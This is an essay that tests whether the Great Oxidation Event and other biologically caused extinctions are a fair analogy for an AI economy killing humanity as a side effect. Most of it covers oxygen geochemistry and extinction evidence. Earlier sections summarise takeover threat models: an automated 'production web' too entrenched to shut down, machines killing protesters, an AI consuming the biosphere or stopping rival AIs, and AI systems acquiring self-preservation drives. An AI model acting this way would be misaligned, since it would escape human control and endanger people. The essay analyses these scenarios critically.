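# The Great Oxidation Event and other extinctions caused by living things as analogies for AI economies

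## What is the claim about oxygen, extinction and AI?

The Great Oxidation Event, which began roughly 2.4 billion years ago, was the first lasting rise of free oxygen in Earth's atmosphere. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, which use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. Until then, life had evolved with almost no oxygen, which damages cells that lack defences against it. Popular accounts often describe the event as a mass poisoning in which one group of microbes flourished and its waste killed much of the life around it.

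Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat the Great Oxidation Event as a precedent. They worry that an economy of machines could spread over the planet and alter it until people can no longer live there, without anyone intending it. Researchers have proposed that living things also caused other extinctions, for example when plants spread onto land. The strength of the comparison depends partly on what happened in those episodes and partly on how closely a machine economy would resemble a population of microbes.

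### Terms and dates

Geologists count back from the present in millions of years (Ma) or billions of years (Ga). The Great Oxidation Event began at about 2.4 Ga, and the dinosaurs other than birds died out at about 65 Ma. On this scale, a "rapid" event can last a few hundred thousand years.

An anaerobe is an organism that lives without oxygen. Some tolerate oxygen, but it harms strict anaerobes. An oxygen sink is any process that removes free oxygen, such as its reaction with volcanic gases or with iron dissolved in seawater. Affholder (2026) states in *Eco-Evolutionary dynamics of oxygenic and anoxygenic photosyntheses in the late Archean* that for oxygen to build up in the air during the Great Oxidation Event, photosynthesis had to produce more of it than the sinks removed.

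A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of species worldwide in a geologically short time. *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (Frank and Sullivan, 2013) uses a common threshold of about three-quarters of all species and lists five such events in the past 550 million years. The mildest, in the Devonian period (359 million years ago), eliminated about 75% of species, and the worst, at the end of the Permian (251 million years ago), eliminated about 96%. All five happened long after the Great Oxidation Event, when animals and plants were leaving fossils that palaeontologists can count. By-product extinction, the kind at issue here, is extinction caused by a side effect of another population's growth, without predation, attack or intent.

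In this comparison, an AI economy is a network of firms, factories and machines run mostly by AI systems, with no single system in charge. A replicator is anything that copies itself and passes on its traits, so that selection can act on the copies. Bacteria are replicators, but it is disputed whether AI systems are replicators in any sense that matters. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives towards self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, find that argument "not compelling as it stands".

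### The argument

Set out in steps, the claim runs like this:

1. Growing populations change their surroundings, because they use things up and give off waste.
2. Some of those changes are lethal to other living things.
3. The changes kill whether or not anyone intends them to.
4. An AI economy would be a growing population of this kind.
5. So an AI economy could kill humanity as a side effect of its growth.

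The Great Oxidation Event can support only the argument's assumption about biology. If cyanobacteria really did wipe out much of the life around them, then living things have caused extinction on a planetary scale as a by-product at least once, so the idea is not fantasy. The step from microbes to an AI economy needs separate evidence. Growth alone would not be enough. The machines would have to alter air, water or land on a very large scale, in a way that they could tolerate and people could not, and people would have to fail to stop them. People could try to stop the machines by passing laws or switching them off, whereas anaerobes had no such means of stopping cyanobacteria 2.4 billion years ago.

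### Who makes it

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 essay in the journal *SuperIntelligence*, makes the claim explicitly. It matches thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could go wrong with cases from history and nature. The oxygen example comes at the end of a section on externalities, which are costs that fall on bystanders. It is the only example in the section that humans didn't cause and the only one presented as a mass extinction; the others are fossil fuels, antibiotic overuse, leaded petrol, microplastics and space debris. According to the essay, photosynthesis using water gave cyanobacteria an enormous gain in capability, but the oxygen it released as waste was toxic to "almost all existing life" and caused a mass extinction of anaerobic life.

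The essay calls the Great Oxidation Event a "concrete, extinction-level precedent" for the worry about a paperclip maximiser. This is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it converts everything within reach into them because nothing in its goal makes it stop. The comparison fits in one respect, since cyanobacteria turned water and sunlight into more cyanobacteria regardless of what happened to anaerobes.

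The passage is weak evidence about geology, though, because the essay's reference list contains no geological work to support the claim that oxygen killed nearly everything. The author wrote the essay with extensive help from ChatGPT and Gemini. That doesn't prove it is wrong, but one reader traced another of its examples, a Soviet factory that supposedly met its targets by making useless giant nails, to a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine. Another reader objected that the essay lists failures but omits successes, since bodies and societies often fight off the dangers it describes, and life has flourished despite cancer and parasites. The author agreed that including those successes would have made the essay stronger.

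In 2021, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a more detailed story of a lethal machine economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with software that does managers' work. Firms that adopt it outpace those that do not, so nearly all adopt it. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start to trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Human employees leave with generous pensions. Goods become very cheap, which protects the companies from competition law because regulators find no harm to consumers. The companies have also moved to digital currencies that regulators struggle to follow.

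By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the facilities are too widespread, well defended and closely tied to daily needs for anyone to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which the machines do not need, then dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

Critch tells the story three times to show that it ends the same way even when the details change. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed by the companies. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whichever people or firms carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In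 the production web, competitive pressure pushes events towards the same outcome, so making one company safe, or closing it, would not be enough to prevent it.

None of the three versions mentions the Great Oxidation Event, in which oxygen accumulated 2.4 billion years ago and threatened organisms that could not tolerate it. Critch's story describes the opposite change, in which oxygen disappears and kills organisms that need it. The two cases share only the general pattern of one population changing the conditions that another depends on. Critch devotes paragraphs to why regulators fail but only one sentence to the ruin of the environment, and he does not explain how factories would use up all the oxygen in the atmosphere.

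Critch came closer to a physical mechanism four years later. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined human extinctions by whether anyone meant to kill. In the unintentional case, robots become the main producers and consumers, and people lose first their economic influence and then their votes. Solar panels earn more than crops, so they replace farmland and food runs short. In some regions, pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't harm machines. Most of the deaths come from starvation, but not all are by-products of the machines' economy. Some people turn to violent protest, and the machines kill them "as pests".

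Writers who expect disaster usually argue that a capable AI would not leave people alone even if it were indifferent to them, because it could still use the matter and energy in living things. The Sun offers vastly more energy than forests and animals do, but an AI could take both, and living things would be worth harvesting if they yielded more energy than collecting it used. If the AI built structures around the Sun to capture its light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it. They add that people who had built one superintelligence could build a second, which the first would have reason to prevent.

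These considerations all lead to human extinction, but in different ways. Taking the sunlight would kill people strictly as a by-product, which closely resembles the oxygen case. Burning the biosphere for fuel is more like predation, and removing people because they might build a rival is deliberate, even without hatred. The oxygen precedent supports only the loss of sunlight and similar cases. Proponents add that indifference is dangerous because the weak depend on care for protection. Horses survived the arrival of the car in much smaller numbers, and largely because some people like them. Making an AI care about people in that way is part of the alignment problem, the unsolved task of giving AI systems goals that suit human beings.

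Scientists had compared the oxidation event with technological growth before any of this, without AI in view. Frank and Sullivan, an astrophysicist and an astronomer, ask how long a "species with energy-intensive technology" can be expected to last, on Earth or anywhere else. They start with a toy model in which a population $N$ lives off a renewable stock of energy $E$, such as trees:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = bE\left(1 - \frac{E}{K}\right) - aEN, \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = caEN - mN$$

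Here $b$ is the rate at which the stock regrows, $K$ the largest stock the land can carry, $a$ the rate of harvest, $c$ the growth in population that each unit harvested allows, and $m$ the death rate. Population and stock rise and fall in shrinking swings until both settle at steady values, with the stock at $m/ca$. In this model, a population that only consumes a renewable resource reaches a balance with it.

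Frank and Sullivan represent the danger with a third quantity, $r_f = D_t/D_n$, which is the disturbance to the planet that a species' technology causes, divided by the disturbance that would occur without it. For humans today, the numerator includes the energy that industrial carbon dioxide traps, and the denominator includes the energy that volcanic carbon dioxide traps. When the ratio rises far above one, the planet changes state faster than the species can evolve. Frank and Sullivan sketch one path on which population and energy use overshoot and collapse, and another on which they level off in time. They drew both by hand as a plan for later modelling, so the curves don't show how likely either path is.

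The paper uses the Great Oxidation Event as evidence that life can greatly change a planet. By its figures, oxygen was below a hundred-thousandth of its present level and then rose at least ten-thousandfold. But the paper never calls the event a mass extinction. In its account, organisms that could not detoxify oxygen retreated to places without it, while others gained a way of extracting energy from food that was about sixteen times as efficient. The paper also describes an energy-hungry civilisation that damages the conditions for its own survival, whereas the AI argument needs a population that ruins conditions for others and carries on.

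### A weak and a strong reading

People use the precedent to support two different claims. The weak claim is that an AI economy could kill humanity as a by-product, and that this possibility is serious enough to guard against. The strong claim is that this outcome is likely, or that it will happen by default unless someone prevents it.

Critch and Tsimerman hold the weak claim, and present their scenarios as possibilities that people can work to avoid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction, holds the strong claim. In a passage that *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes, MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". "Directly" includes deliberate killing, so MIRI could be right even if by-product extinction is not the likely route.

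The two readings need different evidence. One well-attested case of by-product extinction would strongly support the claim that such extinctions can happen, at least among microbes, but we could infer almost nothing from it about how often they do. To estimate that, we would also have to count the growing populations that left their neighbours alive. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, an opinion article published in Scientific American the week after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, gives a place to start. It points out that bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, since new ways of living do not always eliminate the old ones. But the article also describes two states under AI rule, one that devotes itself to its people's pleasures and one that spends less on them and more on resources and technology. It predicts that the second would grow stronger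 and perhaps dispense with its humans altogether. It also notes that machines need neither oxygen nor organic food, which might let them live elsewhere or might leave them with no reason to preserve either on Earth.

Others reject the strong reading. An essay in Noema calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" that rests on dubious assumptions about how life evolves in the long run. A critic can hold this view and still accept the weak reading, because something extremely unlikely is still possible.

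### Four tests for a precedent

An episode from Earth's history supports the argument only so far as it resembles what the argument describes. Four questions apply to each:

1. Did organisms cause the change? The extinction at 65 Ma fails here, since most evidence points to the impact of an asteroid or comet. Many cases are mixed, with volcanoes or shifting continents at work alongside living things, and then the size of the organisms' share matters.
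2. Did the change do the killing? A shift in the air and a wave of deaths may fall close together in the record without one having caused the other. Dates at 2.4 Ga can be uncertain by millions of years, which leaves a lot of room for coincidence.
3. How much died? The death of most species worldwide would be a precedent for human extinction in a way that a local die-off, or a retreat into mud and deep water, would not.
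4. Was the harm a by-product? If the spreading organisms ate their victims or infected them, the case belongs with predation and disease. To count here, the deaths must have followed from waste, from the loss of something the victims needed, or from some other side effect of growth.

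## How did microbes fill the air with oxygen?

Cyanobacteria make oxygen while building organic matter from carbon dioxide and water. With CH₂O standing for organic matter of any kind, the reaction is

$$\mathrm{CO_2 + H_2O + light \rightarrow CH_2O + O_2}$$

Respiration runs this reaction backwards. When a cell burns its own sugar, or another organism eats the cell, each carbon atom uses up one molecule of oxygen, as much as photosynthesis released. If all organic matter were respired, photosynthesis could continue forever without adding oxygen to the air. *Atmospheric Evolution* (Goldblatt, 2017) calls it a common misconception to equate the oxygen in the air with the oxygen that photosynthesis produces.

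The gain in oxygen lasts only if dead cells are buried before anything consumes them. Some sink into mud, and when the mud hardens into rock it locks their carbon away and leaves their oxygen behind. Sedimentary rock now holds about $1\times10^{21}$ moles of organic carbon (a mole is about $6\times10^{23}$ atoms or molecules). By Goldblatt's figures, the matching oxygen is about 30 times the amount in today's atmosphere. Movements of the crust lift some old mudstone back to the surface, where its carbon reacts with oxygen. The long-run gain in oxygen therefore depends on how much carbon burial exceeds this weathering.

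Before the Great Oxidation Event there was too little oxygen for much respiration of this kind. Microbes instead broke down dead matter by fermentation and turned it into methane and carbon dioxide:

$$\mathrm{2CH_2O \rightarrow CH_4 + CO_2}$$

Photosynthesis had released two molecules of oxygen in making that organic matter, and one molecule of methane uses up exactly two of oxygen when the gases react in the air:

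$$\mathrm{CH_4 + 2O_2 \rightarrow CO_2 + 2H_2O}$$

The oxygen produced and the oxygen used again cancel out unless something interrupts the cycle, such as burial or the escape of hydrogen to space. Ultraviolet radiation splits methane high in the atmosphere, and the hydrogen is light enough to escape. The remaining carbon atom uses one oxygen molecule instead of the two that a whole methane molecule would use, so one is left over. For air with 100 parts per million of methane, Goldblatt gives a gain of $0.7\times10^{12}$ moles of oxygen a year. Over the first half of Earth's history, that adds up to about 50 times the oxygen in today's air.

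### The sinks and a toy budget

Oxygen had plenty to react with on the early Earth. Volcanoes released hydrogen, hydrogen sulphide and other gases that combine with it. Hot springs on the sea floor fed dissolved iron into the ocean, where oxygen turned it into rust that sank. Microbes supplied methane, which also reacts with oxygen. Once the air held some oxygen, minerals on land absorbed it too. Goldblatt cites estimates that iron and sulphur in rocks have absorbed about 100 times as much oxygen over the planet's history as the air now contains.

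A toy budget shows why oxygen can stay close to zero for a very long time while microbes keep making it. Let $O$ be the amount of oxygen in the air and $S$ the yearly supply that burial and hydrogen escape leave over:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = S - V\,\frac{O}{O+h}$$

Here $V$ is the most oxygen that the sinks can remove in a year, which depends on how fast volcanoes and hot springs deliver fresh material, and $h$ is the amount of oxygen in the air at which the sinks work at half that rate. For illustration, we can use invented values of $10^{13}$ moles a year for $V$ and $10^{12}$ moles for $h$, which is far less than the $3.7\times10^{19}$ moles of oxygen in today's air.

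| Supply (moles a year) | Surplus over the sinks | What happens to oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9\times10^{13}$ | None | It settles at about one four-millionth of today's amount |
| $1.1\times10^{13}$ | $10^{12}$ | It reaches today's amount in about 37 million years |
| $2\times10^{13}$ | $10^{13}$ | It reaches today's amount in about 4 million years |

Below the threshold, the sinks remove oxygen faster as supply rises, so almost none accumulates. Once supply passes the threshold, they are at full capacity and the excess builds up. Between the first row and the second, supply rises by less than a quarter, but the final amount of oxygen is millions of times larger. A fall in $V$ with no change in the microbes' output would have the same effect.

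The last row is generous. *Bistability of atmospheric oxygen and the Great Oxidation* (Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson, 2006) assumes that a fraction $6\times10^{-9}$ of the buried carbon weathers out of the rock each year. If there are $10^{21}$ moles of buried carbon and burial equals weathering, burial is about $6\times10^{12}$ moles a year, before other sinks remove any oxygen. Real sinks also grow as oxygen rises, because oxygen reacts with rocks on land. The Great Oxidation Event therefore didn't raise oxygen to today's level. Estimates commonly put oxygen afterwards at 1 to 10% of that level, and it may later have dropped below 1%.

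### Why the change could be abrupt

In the toy budget, oxygen climbs steadily once it passes the threshold. Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson argue that the real rise was much more sudden, and that the threshold was the point at which the air held enough oxygen to form an ozone layer, which protects oxygen from its largest sink, methane. Earlier accounts placed the threshold at the point where burial exceeded the supply of volcanic gases and other reactive material.

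Methane and oxygen react quickly only after ultraviolet light splits water vapour in the lower atmosphere. This produces hydroxyl radicals, short-lived fragments that start the reaction. Ozone, which forms from oxygen, absorbs ultraviolet light. Once oxygen passes about $2\times10^{-5}$ of its present level, an ozone layer starts to form and less ultraviolet light reaches the water vapour below. Fewer hydroxyl radicals then form, so methane destroys oxygen more slowly, and the extra oxygen makes more ozone. Oxygen keeps rising until something else limits it, such as the oxidation of rocks, as *Dynamics of the Great Oxidation Event from a 3D photochemical-climate model* (2022) describes.

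In the simplified form of the 2006 model, oxygen is steady when

$$Q\,N = W(O)\left(\frac{r}{s}\right)^{0.7}$$

The left side is the oxygen that life sends into the air, where $N$ is net photosynthetic production and $Q$ is the fraction that other microbes do not use first. The right side is the oxygen lost to methane. Reactive material enters at a rate $r$ and leaves as escaping hydrogen at a rate $s$ for each unit of methane, so the air holds $r/s$ units of methane. The factor $W$ rises with oxygen at first, then falls once ozone forms. Under some conditions the equation therefore has two stable solutions, one below $10^{-5}$ of today's oxygen and one above $5\times10^{-3}$, with an unstable one between them.

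In the model, more than one change can switch oxygen from the low state to the high one. If $r$ drops to a quarter of its earlier value, as the decline of iron-rich sediments suggests it may have, the transition takes about 150,000 years. If photosynthetic production rises by 3%, it takes about 50,000 years. That rise in production would shift the carbon isotopes in limestone by less than the normal scatter in the record, so geologists might never identify it. Returning to the low state would require a much larger rise in $r$ than the fall that caused the switch, and would take 3 to 7 million years.

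Later work has kept the feedback but revised some of the details. Cooke, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A revised lower estimate of ozone columns during Earth's oxygenated history*, calculated up to 4.68 times less ozone for a given amount of oxygen than earlier models had. A thinner ozone layer lets more hydroxyl form, so oxygen may have had to rise further to gain the same protection. Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, still find distinct low and high oxygen levels with a sharp jump between them, but their more detailed model does not allow both levels under the same conditions. They conclude that whether a model allows this depends on which feedbacks it includes.

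### Competition for iron and phosphate

The 2006 model assumes that cyanobacteria were already well established. In *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues (2021) suppose that cyanobacteria were rare at first because they had stronger competitors. These were older photosynthetic bacteria that also needed phosphate but took electrons from dissolved iron, hydrogen or hydrogen sulphide, which takes less energy than splitting water and produces no oxygen. Such bacteria still dominate where there is light but no oxygen.

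The model follows the iron-using bacteria ($x_1$), the cyanobacteria ($x_2$), dissolved iron ($y_1$), phosphate ($y_2$) and oxygen ($z$), in units scaled to remove most constants. Without a small term for migration, its equations are

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1y_1y_2 - x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = c\,x_2y_2 - x_2$$

$$\dot{y}_1 = f_1 - y_1 - x_1y_1y_2 - y_1z, \qquad \dot{y}_2 = f_2 - y_2 - x_1y_1y_2 - x_2y_2$$

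$$\dot{z} = a\,x_2y_2 - b\,z - y_1z$$

In the first pair of equations, the iron users need both iron and phosphate to multiply, while cyanobacteria need only phosphate and multiply at a rate set by $c$. Iron arrives at a rate $f_1$ and phosphate at a rate $f_2$. Cyanobacteria produce oxygen in proportion to $a$, and geological sinks remove it in proportion to $b$. The term $y_1z$ represents rusting, in which oxygen from the cyanobacteria removes the iron that their competitors need.

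Cyanobacteria cannot displace the iron users as long as

$$f_1 - f_2 > \frac{(c+1)(c-1)}{c}$$

In one of the simulations, $c$ is 10 and $f_2$ is 80, so the right side is 9.9. The iron supply starts at 100 and slowly declines, and once it falls below 89.9, the iron users can no longer keep cyanobacteria out. The sinks determine how the takeover happens. When $a$ is also 10, the takeover is gradual if $b$ is above 90, and a later rise in iron can reverse it. If $b$ is below 90, the takeover is sudden, because rusting lets cyanobacteria stay dominant even at iron levels that would once have kept them out.

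If cyanobacteria were scarce, a large proportional fall in the toy budget's sinks would have added little oxygen, since there was hardly any to save. Olejarz and colleagues give more weight to the supply of iron and phosphate, which geology controls. As the Earth's interior cooled, hot springs released less iron, and as continents rose out of the sea, more phosphate washed off them. The result depends on today's oxygen-free waters being a fair guide to the ancient ocean.

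In a recent review, *The Great Oxidation Event (GOE)*, planetary scientist Andrew Ingersoll (2025) treats the ozone and nutrient feedbacks as versions of one idea. He compares the event to a climate tipping point, such as the runaway growth of ice sheets that reflect sunlight and cool the planet further. The crust and ocean oxidised slowly over hundreds of millions of years, and then a feedback quickly shifted the air from one state to another. This explains how oxygen could rise suddenly after a long delay without any large outside shock.

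Ingersoll also proposes a new feedback, in which cyanobacteria made oxygen faster as it became more plentiful. This might have happened because they couple respiration closely to photosynthesis, and respiration yields much more energy with oxygen. He acknowledges that cells cannot respire this way until oxygen is already fairly plentiful, but suggests that it could have collected in bubbles inside microbial mats while the open air had almost none. The idea is still speculative. Ingersoll chose the feedback curve for illustration rather than deriving it from physics, and tuned it so that the jump in oxygen falls at 2.3 billion years ago.

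### Dating the rise

Sulphur provides the best date for the rise of oxygen. Its isotopes (atoms of one element with different masses) include sulphur-32, sulphur-33 and sulphur-34. Most natural processes sort isotopes by mass, so they change the proportion of sulphur-33 about half as much as that of sulphur-34. Sulphur in rocks older than about 2.4 billion years doesn't follow this pattern. The usual explanation is that ultraviolet light split volcanic sulphur dioxide in the air. *Transient oxidation of hazes a source of nutrients* (Maratrat, Jaziri and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as active only where oxygen is scarce. The sulphur then left the air in several chemical forms, which carried different isotope mixtures to the sea floor. When oxygen increased, nearly all the sulphur turned into sulphate and these differences disappeared.

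Other rocks provide similar evidence. Old river sands contain grains of pyrite and uraninite, minerals that oxygen would have destroyed, while sandstones reddened by rust appear only from about 2.3 Ga. The sulphur signal dates the change more precisely, but it shows only that oxygen passed about a hundred-thousandth of today's level, not how much higher it rose.

Ingersoll dates the event to 2.33 Ga and says it lasted 30 million years or less, a limit set partly by the precision of the dating. But Poulton, Bekker and Cumming (2021), in *A 200-million-year delay in permanent atmospheric oxygenation*, studied marine sediments from South Africa and found that oxygen first crossed the threshold at about 2.43 Ga, after which the sulphur anomaly came and went for roughly 200 million years. Oxygen became permanent only at about 2.22 Ga, some 100 million years later than geologists had thought.

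*A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth's Great Oxidation Episode* (Alcott, Mills and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the same researchers, proposes a cause for these swings. After a glaciation, weathering washed a pulse of phosphorus into the sea, microbes grew faster, and more carbon went into the mud. Oxygen rose and reacted with rocks on land, which sent sulphate to the ocean. Other microbes turned the sulphate into sulphide, which released phosphorus from the sediment for further growth. When the sulphate ran low, iron minerals trapped the phosphorus again and oxygen production fell.

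There is some doubt about the flickering. Alcott and colleagues note that rivers can carry old grains with the anomaly into younger mud, that later chemical changes can alter the signal, and that it may have varied from place to place. If the swings were real, they count against the strongest form of the 2006 model. That model offered the difficulty of going back as a possible reason why oxygen never returned to its old level, but the South African record suggests that it returned repeatedly. A long unstable period can still include fast individual jumps. Wogan, Catling and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid timescale for an oxic transition during the Great Oxidation Event*, simulated the chemistry of the air over time and found that large swings were possible during the first rise.

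### The long wait

Researchers disagree about when cyanobacteria began to make oxygen. Some think they began long before oxygen built up in the air, and *Anoxygenic photosynthesis and the delayed oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere* puts the gap at up to a billion years. Iron and molybdenum isotopes suggest that sunlit seawater held some oxygen 3.2 to 3.0 billion years ago, and estimates from the rate of genetic change date the machinery that splits water to make oxygen to before 3.5 billion years ago. Several chemical traces also point to brief "whiffs" of oxygen about 2.5 billion years ago.

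The late view holds that oxygen-producing photosynthesis arose shortly before the Great Oxidation Event. Ward and colleagues, as recounted by Ingersoll, argue that at modern rates of photosynthesis, cyanobacteria would have overwhelmed the planet's oxygen sinks in about 100,000 years. A late origin would therefore be a simpler explanation than a delay of several hundred million years. Supporters also cite work suggesting that the apparent whiffs of earlier oxygen are a product of later weathering, when oxygen-rich water reached old rocks. But modern rates are a poor guide to an ocean where phosphate may have been scarce and cyanobacteria may have faced strong competitors for it, so the calculation does not rule out an early start.

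Horne and colleagues tested this with a model that follows carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus from the early Earth to the present. In their model, the event begins when photosynthetic production $N$ and the net supply of reactive material $R$, both in moles of oxygen a year, satisfy

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{R}} > 6\times10^{8}$$

If $R$ is $10^{12}$, production has to exceed $6\times10^{14}$, or 600 times the supply of reactive material. Photosynthesis could therefore outpace the sinks and still not produce lasting oxygen in the air.

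They then varied the date when photosynthesis began and found that an earlier start led to a longer wait for oxygen to rise. When it began after 3 billion years ago, oxygen rose almost at once. When it began much earlier, few continents had formed and little phosphorus had built up on them, so production stalled below the threshold. The shortage lasted because minerals removed phosphorus efficiently in an ocean with oxygen near the surface and none below. This makes a very long gap between photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen plausible, but only if early seas were short of phosphorus. Some geologists read phosphate minerals in ancient rocks as evidence that phosphorus levels were close to today's or higher, in which case something else limited the microbes.

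### How far were organisms the cause?

The oxygen came from living things. Goldblatt and colleagues cite calculations that the air held less than a million-millionth of today's oxygen before life began. Without photosynthesis, no change in volcanoes or continents could have made the air rich in oxygen.

The case for a geological cause is about when oxygen rose. Hydrogen escaping to space slowly oxidised the planet and weakened its oxygen sinks. This escape needed sunlight and gravity, but it also relied on microbes, which made most of the methane that carried the hydrogen upwards. Volcanic activity depended less on life. *Mantle data imply a decline of oxidizable volcanic gases* proposes that volcanic gases gradually became less able to use up oxygen, until oxygen was supplied faster than they could remove it. Goldblatt and colleagues had objected in 2006 that this idea seemed to conflict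 with the geological evidence, but the later paper revives it with new mantle data. *Decreasing extents of Archean serpentinization* adds that seawater reacted less with iron-rich rock over time, which weakened another process that had used up oxygen.

Several accounts combine biological and geological causes. *Rethinking the Paleoproterozoic Great Oxidation Event* (2012) proposes that cyanobacteria spread worldwide during a burst of continent formation between 2.7 and 2.4 billion years ago, and that the rate at which methane destroyed oxygen fell steeply. Olejarz and colleagues also attribute the event to an "interplay between Earth and life".

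The Sun's light also affected when oxygen rose. *Possible favored Great Oxidation Event scenario on exoplanets around M-Stars* (2026) models a planet around a small red star, whose light allows ozone to form more easily. In this model, if photosynthesis arises when it did on Earth, oxygen rises earlier than it did here.

The Great Oxidation Event passes the first test, that organisms caused the change. Cyanobacteria supplied the oxygen, and without them the air would have changed little even if the sinks had disappeared. But other causes contributed, and the cyanobacteria's own increase probably depended on less iron and more phosphate reaching the sea. Their share of the cause is larger if the late date for cyanobacteria is right, because the air then changed soon after they appeared. If the early date is right, they released oxygen for hundreds of millions of years while rocks, gases and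 methane used up nearly all of it.

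## Did the rise of oxygen cause a mass extinction?

Nobody has found direct evidence that the rise of oxygen caused a mass extinction. The belief that it wiped out most early life is an inference from modern biology. Oxygen harms strict anaerobes today, and almost everything alive before about 2.4 billion years ago was an anaerobe, so it is reasonable to infer that oxygen killed many of them. Whether most species died out depends on how fast oxygen rose, how far it spread and what defences microbes already had.

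### Where the claim comes from

The idea that oxygen was an ancient poison is older than the claim that it caused a mass extinction. In the late 1960s the American geologist Preston Cloud proposed that the first cyanobacteria could not tolerate the oxygen they produced, and survived only because iron dissolved in the sea removed it. He thought that once they evolved protective enzymes, they multiplied and their oxygen used up the iron. Better dating later undermined this account by showing that the great iron deposits formed over tens of millions of years rather than in one short burst.

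*Microcosmos* (1986), a history of microbial life by the biologist Lynn Margulis and the writer Dorion Sagan, popularized the phrase "oxygen holocaust". Lane's *Oxygen* (2003) quotes Margulis's description of "by far the greatest crisis the earth has ever endured". In that passage, many kinds of microbe die at once, while others gain resistance by mutating and exchanging genes. The resistant bacteria take over the surface, but even in this best-known version of the catastrophe, anaerobic bacteria survive beneath them in airless mud and soil.

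In a 2003 review of Lane's book for American Scientist, the cell biologist Christian de Duve called the story widely accepted and admitted that he had taken it "more or less for granted". It still circulates in popular media, including TPT's public-television video *That Time Oxygen Almost Killed Everything*. An article that Grist republished from Slate describes a mass extinction of "countless species of bacteria" and presents it as a possible lesson about pollution, though it adds that anaerobes survived at the bottom of the ocean.

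Scholarly articles repeat the claim too, usually in passing. *Toward a Predictive Understanding of Earth's Microbiomes to Address 21st Century Challenges* calls the event "one of Earth's most significant mass extinctions" but cites no source for the claim. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the extinction one of the most disastrous biological events in the planet's history. It also says that oxygen rose to a pressure of about 150 millimetres of mercury, close to today's 160. Most estimates put oxygen after the event at a tenth of today's level or less, so the article probably overstates the level at least ninefold.

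Lane objects that there is "no solid evidence that oxygen ever caused a mass extinction". He suggests there may have been no such extinction because the last common ancestor of all living things already used traces of oxygen, so its descendants inherited some protection. He also points out that oxygen rose in pulses, that bursts of new life followed several of them, and that some mass extinctions, including the one at the end of the Permian, coincided with falling oxygen.

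The point about missing evidence has held up better than the explanation. According to de Duve's review, Lane attributes the early oxygen to ultraviolet light splitting water vapour. But Goldblatt and colleagues cite calculations that put atmospheric oxygen before life began at less than a million-millionth of today's level, which seems far too little to have favoured defences against it. The Permian comparison doesn't help much either. Animals that breathe oxygen suffer when it runs short, but we can infer little from this about how anaerobes fared when it first appeared.

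The 2023 review *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* takes a position between Lane and Margulis. It describes the evidence for a microbial mass extinction as "scant" but says it is reasonable to infer "mass mortality", given how toxic oxygen is to unprotected cells. Microbes can die in huge numbers without going extinct. A litre of seawater today holds about a billion of them, so a poison that killed 999 in every 1,000 would still leave a million per litre.

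### How oxygen harms cells

Cells live by moving electrons from one molecule to another, and oxygen takes up electrons readily. The enzymes used in respiration add four electrons to each oxygen molecule and produce only water. The danger comes when oxygen picks up stray electrons one at a time. Leaving out the hydrogen ions that join along the way, the steps are

$$\mathrm{O_2 \xrightarrow{e^-} O_2^{-} \xrightarrow{e^-} H_2O_2 \xrightarrow{e^-} {}^{\bullet}OH \xrightarrow{e^-} H_2O}$$

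The three products between oxygen and water are superoxide, hydrogen peroxide and the hydroxyl radical. Biochemists call them reactive oxygen species.

Some of their easiest targets are enzymes that contain small clusters of iron and sulphur atoms, on which anaerobes rely heavily. Superoxide and peroxide oxidise a cluster that lies exposed, the cluster loses iron, and the enzyme stops working. The loose iron then reacts with more peroxide:

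$$\mathrm{Fe^{2+} + H_2O_2 \rightarrow Fe^{3+} + OH^- + {}^{\bullet}OH}$$

The hydroxyl radical damages almost any molecule it contacts, including DNA. An anaerobe in air often stops growing well before it dies, because a few essential enzymes fail. Some anaerobes recover if the oxygen goes away soon enough.

Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues (2019) point out in *Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event* that oxygen is dangerous to every organism. Organisms that live in air survive because their enzymes quickly remove the harmful products of oxygen. Superoxide dismutase converts superoxide into oxygen and peroxide, and catalase breaks the peroxide down into oxygen and water.

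Cyanobacteria are still vulnerable to oxygen too. Many turn nitrogen from the air into nutrients using nitrogenase, an enzyme that oxygen disables. In *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025) propose that this weakness limited oxygen to about 2% of the air, roughly a tenth of its present share, because above that level cyanobacteria would have run short of usable nitrogen and produced less oxygen.

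The date of any deaths depends on when oxygen reached harmful levels, which may have been much later than the trace that sulphur isotopes record. That trace corresponds to only 0.0025 micromoles of oxygen per litre of surface seawater. Surface seawater in balance with today's air holds about 250 micromoles per litre, and at 1 to 10% of today's oxygen level it would have held 2.5 to 25.

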